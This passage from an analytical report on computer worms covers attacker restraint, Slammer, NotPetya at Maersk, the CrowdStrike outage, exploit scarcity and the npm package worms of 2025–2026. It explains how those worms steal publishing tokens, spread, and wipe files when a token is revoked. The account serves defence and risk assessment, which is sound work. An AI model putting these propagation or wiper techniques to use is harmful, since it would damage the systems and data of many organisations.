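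Russia may have wanted to avoid angering countries outside the war, which NotPetya had done. It may also have lacked a suitable exploit or preferred to save one for spying. Another likely reason is that worms are poor weapons compared with missiles. Johansmeyer estimates that all the cyberattacks on Ukraine from 2013 to 2020 cost it only about $720 million, with NotPetya accounting for as much as $560 million.

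The war in Ukraine shows that a state can fight a major war for some time without releasing another NotPetya. It is a weaker guide to a war between leading cyber powers. Russia had a strong interest in keeping NATO out of the fighting, and a worm that shut down companies across Europe would have risked drawing NATO in. Russia would not have that reason for restraint if it were already at war with NATO.

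### Why restraint is not enough

The people most willing to launch a destructive worm are now the least able to. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a lone professional hacker could develop an elite exploit within a year at about 0.1 percent, compared with 95 percent for the most capable states. The hacker's chance is low mainly because security has improved.

Multiplying ability by willingness gives the most capable states about a 3 percent chance of launching an attack in a given year. If they were as willing as lone professionals, their chance would be about 80 percent. Lone professionals would also have about an 80 percent chance if they were as able as those states. Restraint therefore makes a large difference for states, but it explains almost nothing about why lone hackers no longer launch large worms.

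Before 2005, by contrast, lone hackers had the means to destroy data, but most of them didn't. Their restraint, or their lack of interest in destruction, limited the damage in those years. This limit depended on what particular people wanted and feared, and an AI system acting on its own might not share those fears.

The leak of the NSA's tools in April 2017 briefly gave everyone access to elite exploits. No lone hacker is known to have used them for a major destructive worm. Restraint may be one reason, but building the rest of the worm also took skill, and there were only about three months before most owners would have installed the patch. By the end of June, two states had each used the exploits to launch destructive worms.

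Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for what those states did. Russia and North Korea may have been unable to develop such exploits themselves, which Halstead and Righetti think is more likely for North Korea. Or they may have had their own exploits and been saving them for espionage, in which case the leak gave them expendable ones to use instead. If the second explanation is right, part of what looks like restraint was a wish to conserve scarce exploits, and it would weaken if good exploits became easy to get.

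## How redundancy, diversity and repair limited the harm

WannaCry and NotPetya spread, but neither caused a lasting collapse. Most internet traffic could bypass failed networks, and no exploit worked on every kind of computer. Owners could also undo most of the damage by reinstalling software and restoring data from backups. Repair seems to have mattered most, because businesses recovered within weeks even when a worm had disabled nearly all their computers. But repair requires surviving copies of the data and enough people to do the work, and a larger attack could leave too few of either.

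### SQL Slammer and the internet's spare capacity

SQL Slammer, which did harm only through its traffic, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in its database software six months earlier. The whole worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected server could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

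Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread but didn't stop it. Each copy sent about 4,000 packets a second early on, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, 75,000 infected servers would have sent 300 million packets a second, but the total levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes because links were full and some networks had failed. If the worm had kept its original pace, an S-curve starting from one server would have reached 90 percent of the vulnerable machines in under three minutes. Even with the congestion, Slammer reached that share within ten minutes.

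The middle of the internet held up much better than the edges. RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, monitored connections between 49 locations. About 40 percent of these connections were congested, and the problems cleared after about eight hours (BGP Expert's *RIPE MS SQL worm analysis* (2003)). *Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2003) found no major impact on the backbone, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between networks. The internet's naming system also kept working. Only 2 of the 13 root server addresses, where computers start when they look up a name, responded noticeably more slowly (Karrenberg's *Impact of MS SQL Worm on DNS Root Name Service on 25.1.2003* (2003)). The trouble seemed to be in the networks near those two servers, not in the servers themselves.

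An organisation with one connection to the internet had no such alternative. John Kristoff, who helped run a university network at the time, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines filled the university's link and made it almost unusable. He concludes that the internet did not crash, but many networks "melted, at least briefly". The large backbones had spare capacity and mostly kept forwarding the worm's packets, which made things worse for the smaller networks connected to them.

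The core was not entirely safe either. When a network drops off the internet or comes back, routers elsewhere have to update their maps, and during the outbreak these updates increased 30- to 60-fold. Lad, Zhao and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack* that a few small networks at the edge could overload routing over a wide area.

Operators ended most of the congestion by blocking the network port that Slammer used, many of them within an hour. They could do this safely because little important traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had attacked ordinary web servers, the same kind of filter could have done more harm than the worm. The filters came too late to prevent infections, since nearly every vulnerable server already had the worm.

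### Services that failed during Slammer

The disruption reached services that few people had thought depended on the internet. CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking* and ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003) describe several. The details about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio come from *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

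| Service | What failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Withdrawals at many of its 13,000 cash machines | Many machines back by mid-afternoon the same day |
| Emergency dispatch near Seattle | Computers serving two police departments and at least 14 fire departments | Hours |
| Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender | Website for payments and loan records | More than two days |
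| Davis-Besse | Safety display | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Davis-Besse | Plant process computer | 6 hours 9 minutes |

The Seattle dispatchers fell back on paper and pencil, which no worm could infect. The cash machines had less protection than the banks believed. Howard Schmidt, a White House cybersecurity adviser, said early reports suggested that the banks' private networks overlapped with parts of the public internet.

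A similar mistake let Slammer into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The owner's firewall blocked the traffic the worm used, but the worm entered the company network through a consultant's separate line, which bypassed the firewall, and then spread to the plant's network. It did not affect the systems that controlled and protected the reactor, and the safety display had an analog backup that kept working (OODA Loop (2003)). The reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its vessel head, so the incident is weak evidence about how operators would cope at a running plant.

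Slammer was an easy test of repair because it existed only in a machine's memory. Davis-Besse's staff could remove it by shutting down the server, then install the patch before reconnecting. If the worm had erased the databases on 75,000 servers, recovery would have depended on their owners' backups.

### Maersk's surviving copy

NotPetya tested backups much more severely at Maersk. The worm crippled the shipping company's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Eight of the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen office still worked.

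The worst loss was the domain controllers, the servers that store the accounts and permissions for a Windows network. Maersk had more than a hundred, and they copied their data to one another, which protects well against unrelated breakdowns. If each of 100 controllers were down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all being down at once would be $0.01^{100}$, effectively zero. But NotPetya could reach every controller that was switched on, so their failures were not independent.

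One controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Andy Greenberg of *Wired* told the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that it was in Ghana. The connection there was too slow to send the data to Maersk's recovery centre in England, and the Ghanaian staff lacked the visas to take it there, so they flew to Nigeria and handed it to someone who carried it to London.

Two former Maersk security chiefs, Andy Powell and Adam Banks, say instead that the surviving copy was in Lagos, Nigeria. The handover may explain why the accounts differ. In both accounts, a power cut saved the data.

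The survival of one controller was less unlikely than it sounds. If each of 100 controllers had an independent 1 percent chance of being offline when NotPetya struck, the chance that at least one would survive was 63 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it was about 10 percent. A company with offices in places with frequent power cuts may have been closer to the 1 percent case. With a backup deliberately kept disconnected, the company would not have needed a controller to be offline by chance.

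It is also unclear how close Maersk came to disaster. Rhysider says the company lost all its backups. But Banks told a conference in 2025 that NotPetya had not infected Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so the company could still recover from backups, although the index to them was on an infected server (Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025)). The chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the company had lost no data. Banks's and Skou's accounts deserve more weight than Rhysider's because both men were in charge at the time. Banks estimates that the surviving controller saved up to four weeks, which suggests that Maersk would have recovered without it, but after a much longer outage.

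How long Maersk took to recover depends on what one counts. Restoring the account system took nine days. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks, but Banks puts full recovery at three months.

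Maersk kept most of its trade in the meantime. Its ships sailed normally, and staff used WhatsApp and Post-it notes to work out what to do with the cargo. Snabe said volume fell by only about 20 percent. Skou said the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

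Maersk also had a lot of help. Banks had about 2,000 people of his own, Deloitte and IBM supplied another 10,000, and companies that had escaped the worm lent him cloud engineers. Even so, the recovery team could not find a shop with enough USB sticks to distribute the new software.

That kind of help would be scarce if thousands of large companies needed it in the same week. If 12,000 people worked for ten days to restore about 49,000 machines, each machine took roughly 2.4 person-days. At that rate, restoring the 148 million machines in the worst-case version of WannaCry would take more than 350 million person-days, or about five weeks for ten million technicians. This estimate is probably too high, because the Maersk effort included servers and complicated business applications, and most computers are simpler to restore. Still, repairs that take one company days could take much longer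 if the whole economy needed them at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and many of them crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million. That is about 13 times as many as NotPetya infected. No worm was involved, but the outage is the best available test of what happens when millions of machines fail at once.

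The repair was simple but hard to automate. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to restart each computer so it could download a corrected file. If the computer crashed again, someone had to start it in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If each manual repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million of them would take about 2.1 million hours.

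Customers still recovered quickly, with many machines running again within hours. After ten days, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). The 1 percent difference was within the usual variation.

The outage also cost little for its size. The risk-analysis firms Parametrix and Cyence estimated the economic loss at $5.4 billion and $1.7 billion respectively, according to Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. That is between $200 and $640 per device, compared with roughly $17,000 per infection for NotPetya. Johansmeyer prefers the lower estimate because the higher one would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, but this is a poor reason, since WannaCry's own total began as a forecast. On either estimate, a computer that crashed with its data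 intact cost far less than one that NotPetya had wiped.

CrowdStrike's customers had advantages that a worm's victims would lack. The company knew what it had sent out and could withdraw the file, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repair. With a worm, the attacker could release a new version as soon as the first fix appeared.

### Why hurricanes cost more

In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer (2024) argues that quick repair is an important reason why cyberattacks cost less than natural disasters. He calls the ease of undoing damage "reversibility". WannaCry reached about 150 countries, while Hurricane Ian mostly struck Florida and the Carolinas, yet the hurricane did about 25 times as much economic damage. He thinks an event's reach matters much less than how much it physically breaks.

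His main example compares two power cuts. In 2015, a cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity grid left 230,000 people without power for up to six hours. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. The cyberattack therefore caused at most 1.4 million person-hours without power, and the storm caused at least 185 million, more than 130 times as many. Ida destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace one by one.

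Johansmeyer concludes that the ease of repair "appears to have created an upper limit" on the economic harm. The CrowdStrike outage and Maersk's recovery both fit this well. Fast repair also reduces the knock-on losses to customers and suppliers, because their business with the victim is interrupted for less time.

But the attack left most equipment usable, while Ida destroyed equipment that crews had to replace. If attackers had wrecked thousands of transformers, crews would have had to replace those too. Stuxnet showed that malicious code can destroy machinery, although it took far more preparation than an ordinary worm. The damage from past attacks was therefore reversible because of what those attacks did, and a different payload could cause damage that is harder to reverse.

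An attacker can also make ordinary computers harder to repair by deleting backups, as in CyRiM's most severe scenario. NotPetya did some of this by accident at Maersk, where it wiped the backup copies of the account system because they were online. If malware damages a computer's firmware, as the Chernobyl virus did by attacking the BIOS, reinstalling Windows does not fix it. Firmware differs between manufacturers, so this damage is harder to spread widely, but a worm could exhaust the supply of replacement parts without damaging every machine.

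In January 2026, Johansmeyer cited an estimate that physical damage in Ukraine came to about $100 billion in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. His annual totals for cyber catastrophes have reached that level only once, more than 20 years ago. But he also listed why cyber losses stay relatively low as a question for future research. His totals support the claim that losses have been small, but they can't be used to distinguish the effect of repair from other explanations. They also exclude large losses at a single company, such as the carmaker JLR's in 2025, which may be cases where repair was slow.

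### The monoculture debate

In September 2003, the security specialists Daniel Geer and Bruce Schneier and five co-authors published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. The paper warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which most computers shared the same flaws and one attack could bring them down. Farmers run a similar risk when they plant a single variety of crop. The paper argued for more variety in the software that businesses and governments used.

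At Maersk, NotPetya disabled practically every Windows machine connected to the company's network, but none of the Linux machines or mainframes. The faulty CrowdStrike file likewise had no effect on computers running Linux or macOS, because those systems did not use it (CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*).

Variety is less useful if a business needs all its systems at once. Suppose each of two different systems has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. A company that can run on either one has a 1 percent chance of having to stop, while a company that needs both has a 19 percent chance, which is worse than the 10 percent it would face with a single system. Maersk's Linux machines helped preserve its data, but they could not run the port terminals while Windows was down. Variety also helps less when computers share a connection with infected ones. Slammer filled such connections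 with traffic, which cut off even the computers it could not infect.

A monoculture also makes repair easier. CrowdStrike could give all its customers the same instructions, and Maersk's staff could install one clean copy of Windows on thousands of PCs. If those machines had run dozens of different systems, each system would have needed its own fix. Variety therefore reduces the number of machines that fail together, but it can make the failed ones slower to repair.

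The 2024 CrowdStrike outage suggests that the danger now lies in shared products that few people notice. The update affected less than 1 percent of Windows machines, but the disruption was broad because, as Microsoft explained, many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. An operating system's market share is a poor measure of how much critical services depend on such products.

Cloud computing creates a similar trade-off. A large provider can keep more copies of its customers' data than most customers could themselves, and has specialists ready to repair faults. But if a worm reached the software the provider uses to manage its data centres, thousands of businesses could lose their main systems and their backups together. None of the worms discussed here has done that, so they give little idea of how long recovery would take.

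### Hospitals, power and the limits of repair

Two publications from 2025 show why repair protects hospitals less well than it protects shipping companies. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. About 58 percent of the services had no clinical role or could not be classified. The study measured whether services were reachable, not whether patients were harmed, but it shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt technology at hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

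Recovering from a deliberate attack can take far longer than the hours that many CrowdStrike customers needed. When a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. That average excludes less serious attacks. Restoring a hospital's records doesn't reverse the harm to a patient who needed treatment while the records were unavailable.

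NotPetya hit several essential services at once. Greenberg counts 22 banks, six power companies and two airports among its Ukrainian victims, along with four hospitals in Kyiv alone. He also describes a health ministry official who needed cash for the metro and food and tried one dead cash machine after another before finding one that worked. The worm infected the power companies' computers, but the blackouts that Greenberg describes came from separate attacks in 2015 and 2016.

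A long blackout would make every other repair harder. Technicians need electricity, communications and a way to reach the machines they are fixing. Maersk lost its internal phones and email, but its staff could still use WhatsApp, hire outside engineers and fly a hard drive to England. An attack that also shut down phone networks, airports and the engineers' employers would take away what Maersk used to recover in two weeks.

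## How patching and better defences made large worms scarce

Large worms became rare after 2004 because Windows became harder to break into and most owners began to receive patches by default. An attacker who wanted to infect millions of machines increasingly needed an elite exploit, and few organisations outside the leading governments could develop one. The two large worms of 2017 appeared only after hackers published some of the NSA's exploits. But since September 2025, worms have spread through the online registries where programmers get code, mostly by using stolen credentials instead of elite exploits.

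### What changed after the early worms

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows and made computers restart. Rapoza (2003), in *Whats Worming Our Way*, wrote that administrators' usual reaction was relief that it hadn't been worse. Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told him that most home and small-office users neither patched their systems nor backed up their files. Northcutt thought a malicious payload could do "trillions of dollars in damage" and that somebody would eventually release one. No worm has done that much damage, and his description of patching habits soon went out of date.

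In January 2002, after Code Red and Nimda, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features. In 2003 the company began releasing patches on a regular schedule, which Halstead and Righetti describe as an explicit response to the worms. In 2004 it turned updates on by default in Windows XP, and the share of XP users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 percent to 90 percent.

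Patching on that scale also slows a worm down. If the number of vulnerable computers falls from 95 in every 100 to 10, a worm that guesses addresses at random takes 9.5 times as long to find each victim. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would now double about every six hours, giving administrators time to react. The fastest worms would still spread too quickly for them. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and even with that slowdown it could have reached most of its remaining targets in about half an hour.

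The same 2004 update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default, which blocked most connections the user had not requested. Home routers had a similar effect. They let several computers share one public internet address, through a method called network address translation, and normally discard incoming traffic that none of those computers requested. A worm that guesses the address therefore reaches the router instead of the computers behind it. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin cited these routers and personal firewalls as reasons no big worm had clogged the internet for several years.

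Routers and firewalls at the edge of a network do much less to stop a worm once it is inside. NotPetya entered networks through an update to an accounting program, then spread between computers on the same network. In 2017, the file-sharing service that EternalBlue attacked was also still reachable from the internet on many Windows machines.

Email worms faced a different obstacle, spam filters. Nine of the 13 large worms from 1999 to 2004 relied on email, and Microsoft introduced a new spam filter in 2003 that caught more than 90 percent of unwanted mail by 2004. Filtering at that rate could be enough to stop a worm. If each infected computer emails 100 people and five of them open the attachment, each infection causes five more. If a filter stops 90 percent of the messages, each infection causes only 0.5 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. Google now claims that its filters catch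 more than 99.9 percent of spam. These figures are for unwanted mail in general, and a new worm might get past a filter more easily than ordinary spam does.

### How sharply the number fell

The table counts the worms in Johansmeyer's first dataset, with the infection figures that Halstead and Righetti collected.

| Years | Large worms | Known to have infected at least a million machines |
|---|---|---|
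| 1999–2004 | 13 | 6 |
| 2005–2008 | 2 | 2 |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 |

The average fell from about two a year before 2005 to one every five years afterwards. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the inflated early damage estimates, which helped worms past the dataset's cutoff. Halstead and Righetti answer that they found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time. The infection counts are better evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's estimate of cost, and they also fall. (WannaCry may belong in the last column too, if the higher estimate of its infections is right.)

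The 2004 defences made large worms less common, but they did not limit how large a successful one could get. Storm Worm infected at least a million computers in 2007 and Conficker about 10 million in 2008, when default updates, firewalls and spam filters were all in place. If 90 percent of 400 million machines are up to date, the other 40 million are not.

Attackers' interests also changed. By 2008, twenty years after the Morris worm, Eric Allman, who wrote the sendmail program it attacked, considered phishing a worse problem for the average user. A criminal who can get a bank password with a fake website has little need for a worm. So the fall in the number of worms doesn't by itself show whether less skilled attackers lost the ability to launch them or lost interest.

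Some evidence suggests that worm writers lost the ability to make large worms. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, which estimated that the average work put into a sample of malicious programs rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight. But the study measured the work done, and some writers may have done more than they needed to.

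Halstead and Righetti say that WannaCry and NotPetya probably took at least one person-year each. But their rough calculation for WannaCry gives a range of 3 to 25 person-months, depending on how many people worked on it. At the low end, WannaCry would have taken less work than MyDoom.

### The gap between a patch and its installation

Slammer, Witty, WannaCry and NotPetya all exploited flaws that already had patches. Slammer appeared six months after the patch for its flaw, and Witty appeared ten days after. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited flaws fixed by the same patch, 59 and 105 days after its release. Faster patching could have prevented most of the infections that came through these flaws, but it would not have helped against a zero-day, which is exploited before a patch exists.

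The figures for WannaCry give a rough idea of how quickly people patched in 2017. RMS estimated that 85 percent of Windows 8 users had protection when the worm struck. If owners install a patch at a steady rate, the share of machines still vulnerable after $t$ days is

$$u(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the time it takes for half the machines to get the patch. A share of 15 percent after 59 days implies that $h$ was about three weeks. By this formula, 37 percent of the machines were still vulnerable on the day EternalBlue leaked, and about 3 percent when NotPetya appeared.

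The last figure is probably too low. Some owners patch within days and others never do, so the share of unpatched machines actually falls faster at first and then levels off. Halstead and Righetti write that most systems would have taken several months to get the patch, which is slower than the RMS estimate implies. Windows 8 users may have patched faster than people with older versions.

Owners have some good reasons to delay patching. A faulty patch can stop a business, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024, so large organisations often test one before they install it everywhere. There may be no convenient time to restart a hospital scanner or a factory controller. Other machines stay unpatched because their software is so old that its maker no longer fixes it, or because their owners don't know they have the vulnerable program.

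A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the vendor changed. Its release therefore starts a race between people writing exploits and people installing the patch. Installing updates by default helped defenders because millions of people no longer had to decide to install them.

### Why elite exploits are scarce

According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit. Nobody outside the agency knows how many people worked on it. Halstead and Righetti assume one to five people, each earning $130,000 a year, and add 40 percent for overheads. That puts the cost at $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars, or about $255,000 to $1.3 million today. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out searches that found nothing.

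Such exploits sell for far more than that. Brokers who buy them from hackers and resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. One broker, Crowdfense, raised its top price from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Halstead and Righetti think EternalBlue could fetch around $10 million at today's prices, because it worked on about 400 million machines.

The prices suggest that few people can do this work. If many lone hackers could produce something worth millions of dollars in a year, they would flood the market and prices would collapse. The rise in prices is weaker evidence that exploits have become harder to find, since break-ins may also have become more valuable to buyers.

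The cost also makes elite exploits a poor investment for a ransomware worm. WannaCry collected about $250,000 in ransoms, a quarter of the lowest broker price. A better-designed worm could earn more, but the buyer would risk the full purchase price on an exploit that defenders would start to patch against as soon as the worm appeared.

EternalBlue, a single exploit, gave an attacker full control of a Windows machine. That is harder now because programs often run in a sandbox, a closed compartment with limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over one program still has to break out and gain higher privileges. Halstead and Righetti, citing Google, estimate that it would now take a chain of three or four exploits to do the same.

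A chain of exploits is also more fragile than a single exploit, because fixing any one of its flaws breaks it. Suppose each flaw independently has a 10 percent chance of being fixed each month. After six months, an exploit that relies on one flaw has a 53 percent chance of still working, and a chain that relies on four has an 8 percent chance.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, keeps a database of zero-days that attackers have been caught using. Halstead and Righetti also searched this database for elite exploits, using an AI model to sort the entries. They found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The developers of these exploits included the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning security researcher.

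The true numbers must be higher, since an exploit can stay secret for years, as EternalBlue did. Still, a criminal or a vandal who had such an exploit would probably use it in a way that people noticed, so the absence of such cases from the database is some evidence that criminals and vandals lack these exploits. The jump in 2025 could mean that elite exploits are becoming less scarce, or only that defenders are catching more of them. It came before the improvement in AI-written exploits that Halstead and Righetti report for 2026.

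### The 2017 leak as a natural experiment

In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers, a hacking group, released elite exploits stolen from the NSA for anyone to use for free. If a shortage of such exploits had been holding worms back, the release should have led to new ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The NSA develops EternalBlue |
| December 2016 | Russian military hackers start work on NotPetya |
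| 9 February 2017 | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot spread |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft about the flaws |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other tools |
| 12 May | North Korea's WannaCry appears |
| 27 June | Russia's NotPetya appears |

The dataset has no large worm from 2009 to 2016, then two within 74 days of the EternalBlue leak, both of which used that exploit. The leak's role is clearer for WannaCry, whose developers already had the ransomware in February but had no way for it to spread until the leak gave them one.

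NotPetya's date is weaker evidence about the effect of publication, because Russian hackers may have had the NSA exploits by February, two months before the leak. The worm also didn't depend on the exploits alone. It could log in to patched machines with passwords it collected using Mimikatz, a free tool. Without EternalBlue it would have infected fewer computers, but it might still have done a lot of damage in Ukraine.

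Elite exploits were scarce whether Russia and North Korea had none or were saving their own for spying, and the leak would have helped them in either case. Halstead and Righetti can't tell which was true, but they estimate that a state team of about 100 hackers has a 33 percent chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, compared with 95 percent for a leading cyber power. The four experts they surveyed gave the 100-hacker team a 27 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 70 percent. Based on these estimates, Russia was probably saving its own exploits, while North Korea could have been in either position.

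Lone hackers had the same tools but did not produce a large destructive worm, which is a difficulty for this explanation. The remaining parts were cheap, since a wiper or ransomware payload like those in the two worms now sells for about $1,000 and the other software was free. The hackers apparently lacked the skill to finish a worm in time.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a lone professional who already has an elite exploit has an 8 percent chance of building the rest of a data-damaging worm within a year. They put the chance at 33 percent for a group of ten experienced hackers. Eight percent a year is roughly 2 percent in three months, so their estimate is consistent with nobody building such a worm in 2017. But they presumably set the estimate so low partly because nobody built one that year.

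EternalRocks suggests the task may have been easier. It was spreading within about a month of the leak and lacked only a destructive payload. If its unknown author worked alone, a lone hacker could have built a destructive worm in 2017, and it was partly luck that none did.

### Worms in the package registries

Most programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that they download from public registries. The largest registry for the JavaScript language is npm, which belongs to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One program can depend on hundreds of packages, most of which its author has never looked at.

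The worms that have spread through npm since September 2025 take advantage of this trust. An attacker gains control of a maintainer's account or release system and publishes a new version of a popular package containing a malicious program. When someone installs that version, the program runs and searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that let software log in by itself. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it adds itself to every package the victim can publish, and the cycle repeats. These are true worms, but they don't need a flaw in Windows or a sophisticated exploit to spread.

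| Worm | Date | Packages affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | More than 500 |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | 796 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 2026 | 42 from the TanStack project and over 170 others |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | 444 |
| Shai-Hulud variant in Tensorlake | October 2026 | 1 known |

The first count comes from GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The second comes from the security company Datadog, as cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Critical Start's *TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Campaigns* covers the May worm. The figures for ChainDrop come from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), and the figures for the latest case come from *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026). In October, Trent judged in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now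 Routine* (2026) that such attacks had gone "from novel to ordinary" within the year.

ChainDrop shows that headline numbers can mislead. The affected packages had two billion installs a month between them, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), but those are normal installs of the clean versions. The poisoned version of keyv, the most popular package, was current for about 100 minutes. At keyv's usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, people and automated systems would have fetched the package about 1.5 million times in that period. Many would have received an older version, because projects often specify an exact version to install.

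The number of confirmed infections is far smaller. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 separate environments and found 453 online repositories that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data. Palo Alto Networks sees only its own customers, so 10 is a minimum. The 444 packages belonged to just over a dozen organisations, because one stolen account could give access to dozens of packages at once.

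### What the package worms have cost

The clearest loss with a dollar figure is about $8.5 million in cryptocurrency. According to The Hacker News (2025), Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, said Shai-Hulud 2.0 had probably exposed the credentials that thieves used to publish a malicious version of its browser extension. The loss was about a hundredth of the minimum for inclusion in Johansmeyer's dataset. After the May attack, OpenAI found two affected employee devices and no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*.

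The full cost is surely higher. Critical Start reports about 500,000 stolen credentials and more than 1,000 affected online services for the wider campaign behind Mini Shai-Hulud, which included at least 20 waves of attacks. It also says the group broke into GitHub's internal source code. Stolen credentials can lead to losses months later that nobody traces back to a worm, so it will be hard to estimate the damage from these totals.

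None of these worms is known to have destroyed data on many machines, but some could have. Shai-Hulud 2.0 carried code that would shred the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. The Datadog analysis doesn't show how often that code ran. Cross reports that the October variant deletes the user's home directory if the victim cancels a stolen GitHub token, which is normally one of the first things a security team does.

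Researchers disagree about whether ChainDrop had a working trap of this kind. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned that ChainDrop checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked, and would run the attacker's commands once the token stopped working. Marinho advised victims to disconnect the machine before cancelling anything. Unit 42 found the code for this monitor in its sample, but nothing that started it. Disconnecting first is sensible either way, because it also stops the theft.

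The package worms therefore show that worms can still spread quickly through many organisations. They don't yet disprove the narrower claim that no worm since 2017 has done billions of dollars in damage. Their creators mostly wanted credentials, and wiping a machine's files would have made it useless for stealing more. The criminals behind Storm Worm and Conficker showed similar restraint. A package worm could still become destructive if someone changed its payload.

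### Removal and reinfection

A registry gives defenders an advantage they lacked in 2003. Tens of thousands of owners had to patch their own servers to close the flaw Slammer exploited, but npm's staff can withdraw a package for everyone at once. In September 2025 GitHub also blocked new uploads that contained known traces of Shai-Hulud. GitHub believes the worm could otherwise have led to an endless stream of attacks.

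Defenders have responded quickly, though the worm has sometimes been faster. In May 2026, attackers published 84 poisoned versions of TanStack packages in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). An outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes, according to TanStack, and npm removed the files that evening (Rescana, *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*).

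The first public warning about ChainDrop came 43 minutes after the first bad release, and the first removal came after 64 minutes. By then the worm had reached accounts that held about half of the 444 packages. Within about nine hours, npm had replaced the 11 packages that started the outbreak, but poisoned versions of at least two others were still available.

Removing a package doesn't clean the computers that have already installed it. Responders at the security company Sygnia found that some victims also used their own poisoned packages internally, so a rebuilt system could reinfect them (IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026)). Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a payload already known to researchers turned up in four more npm releases.

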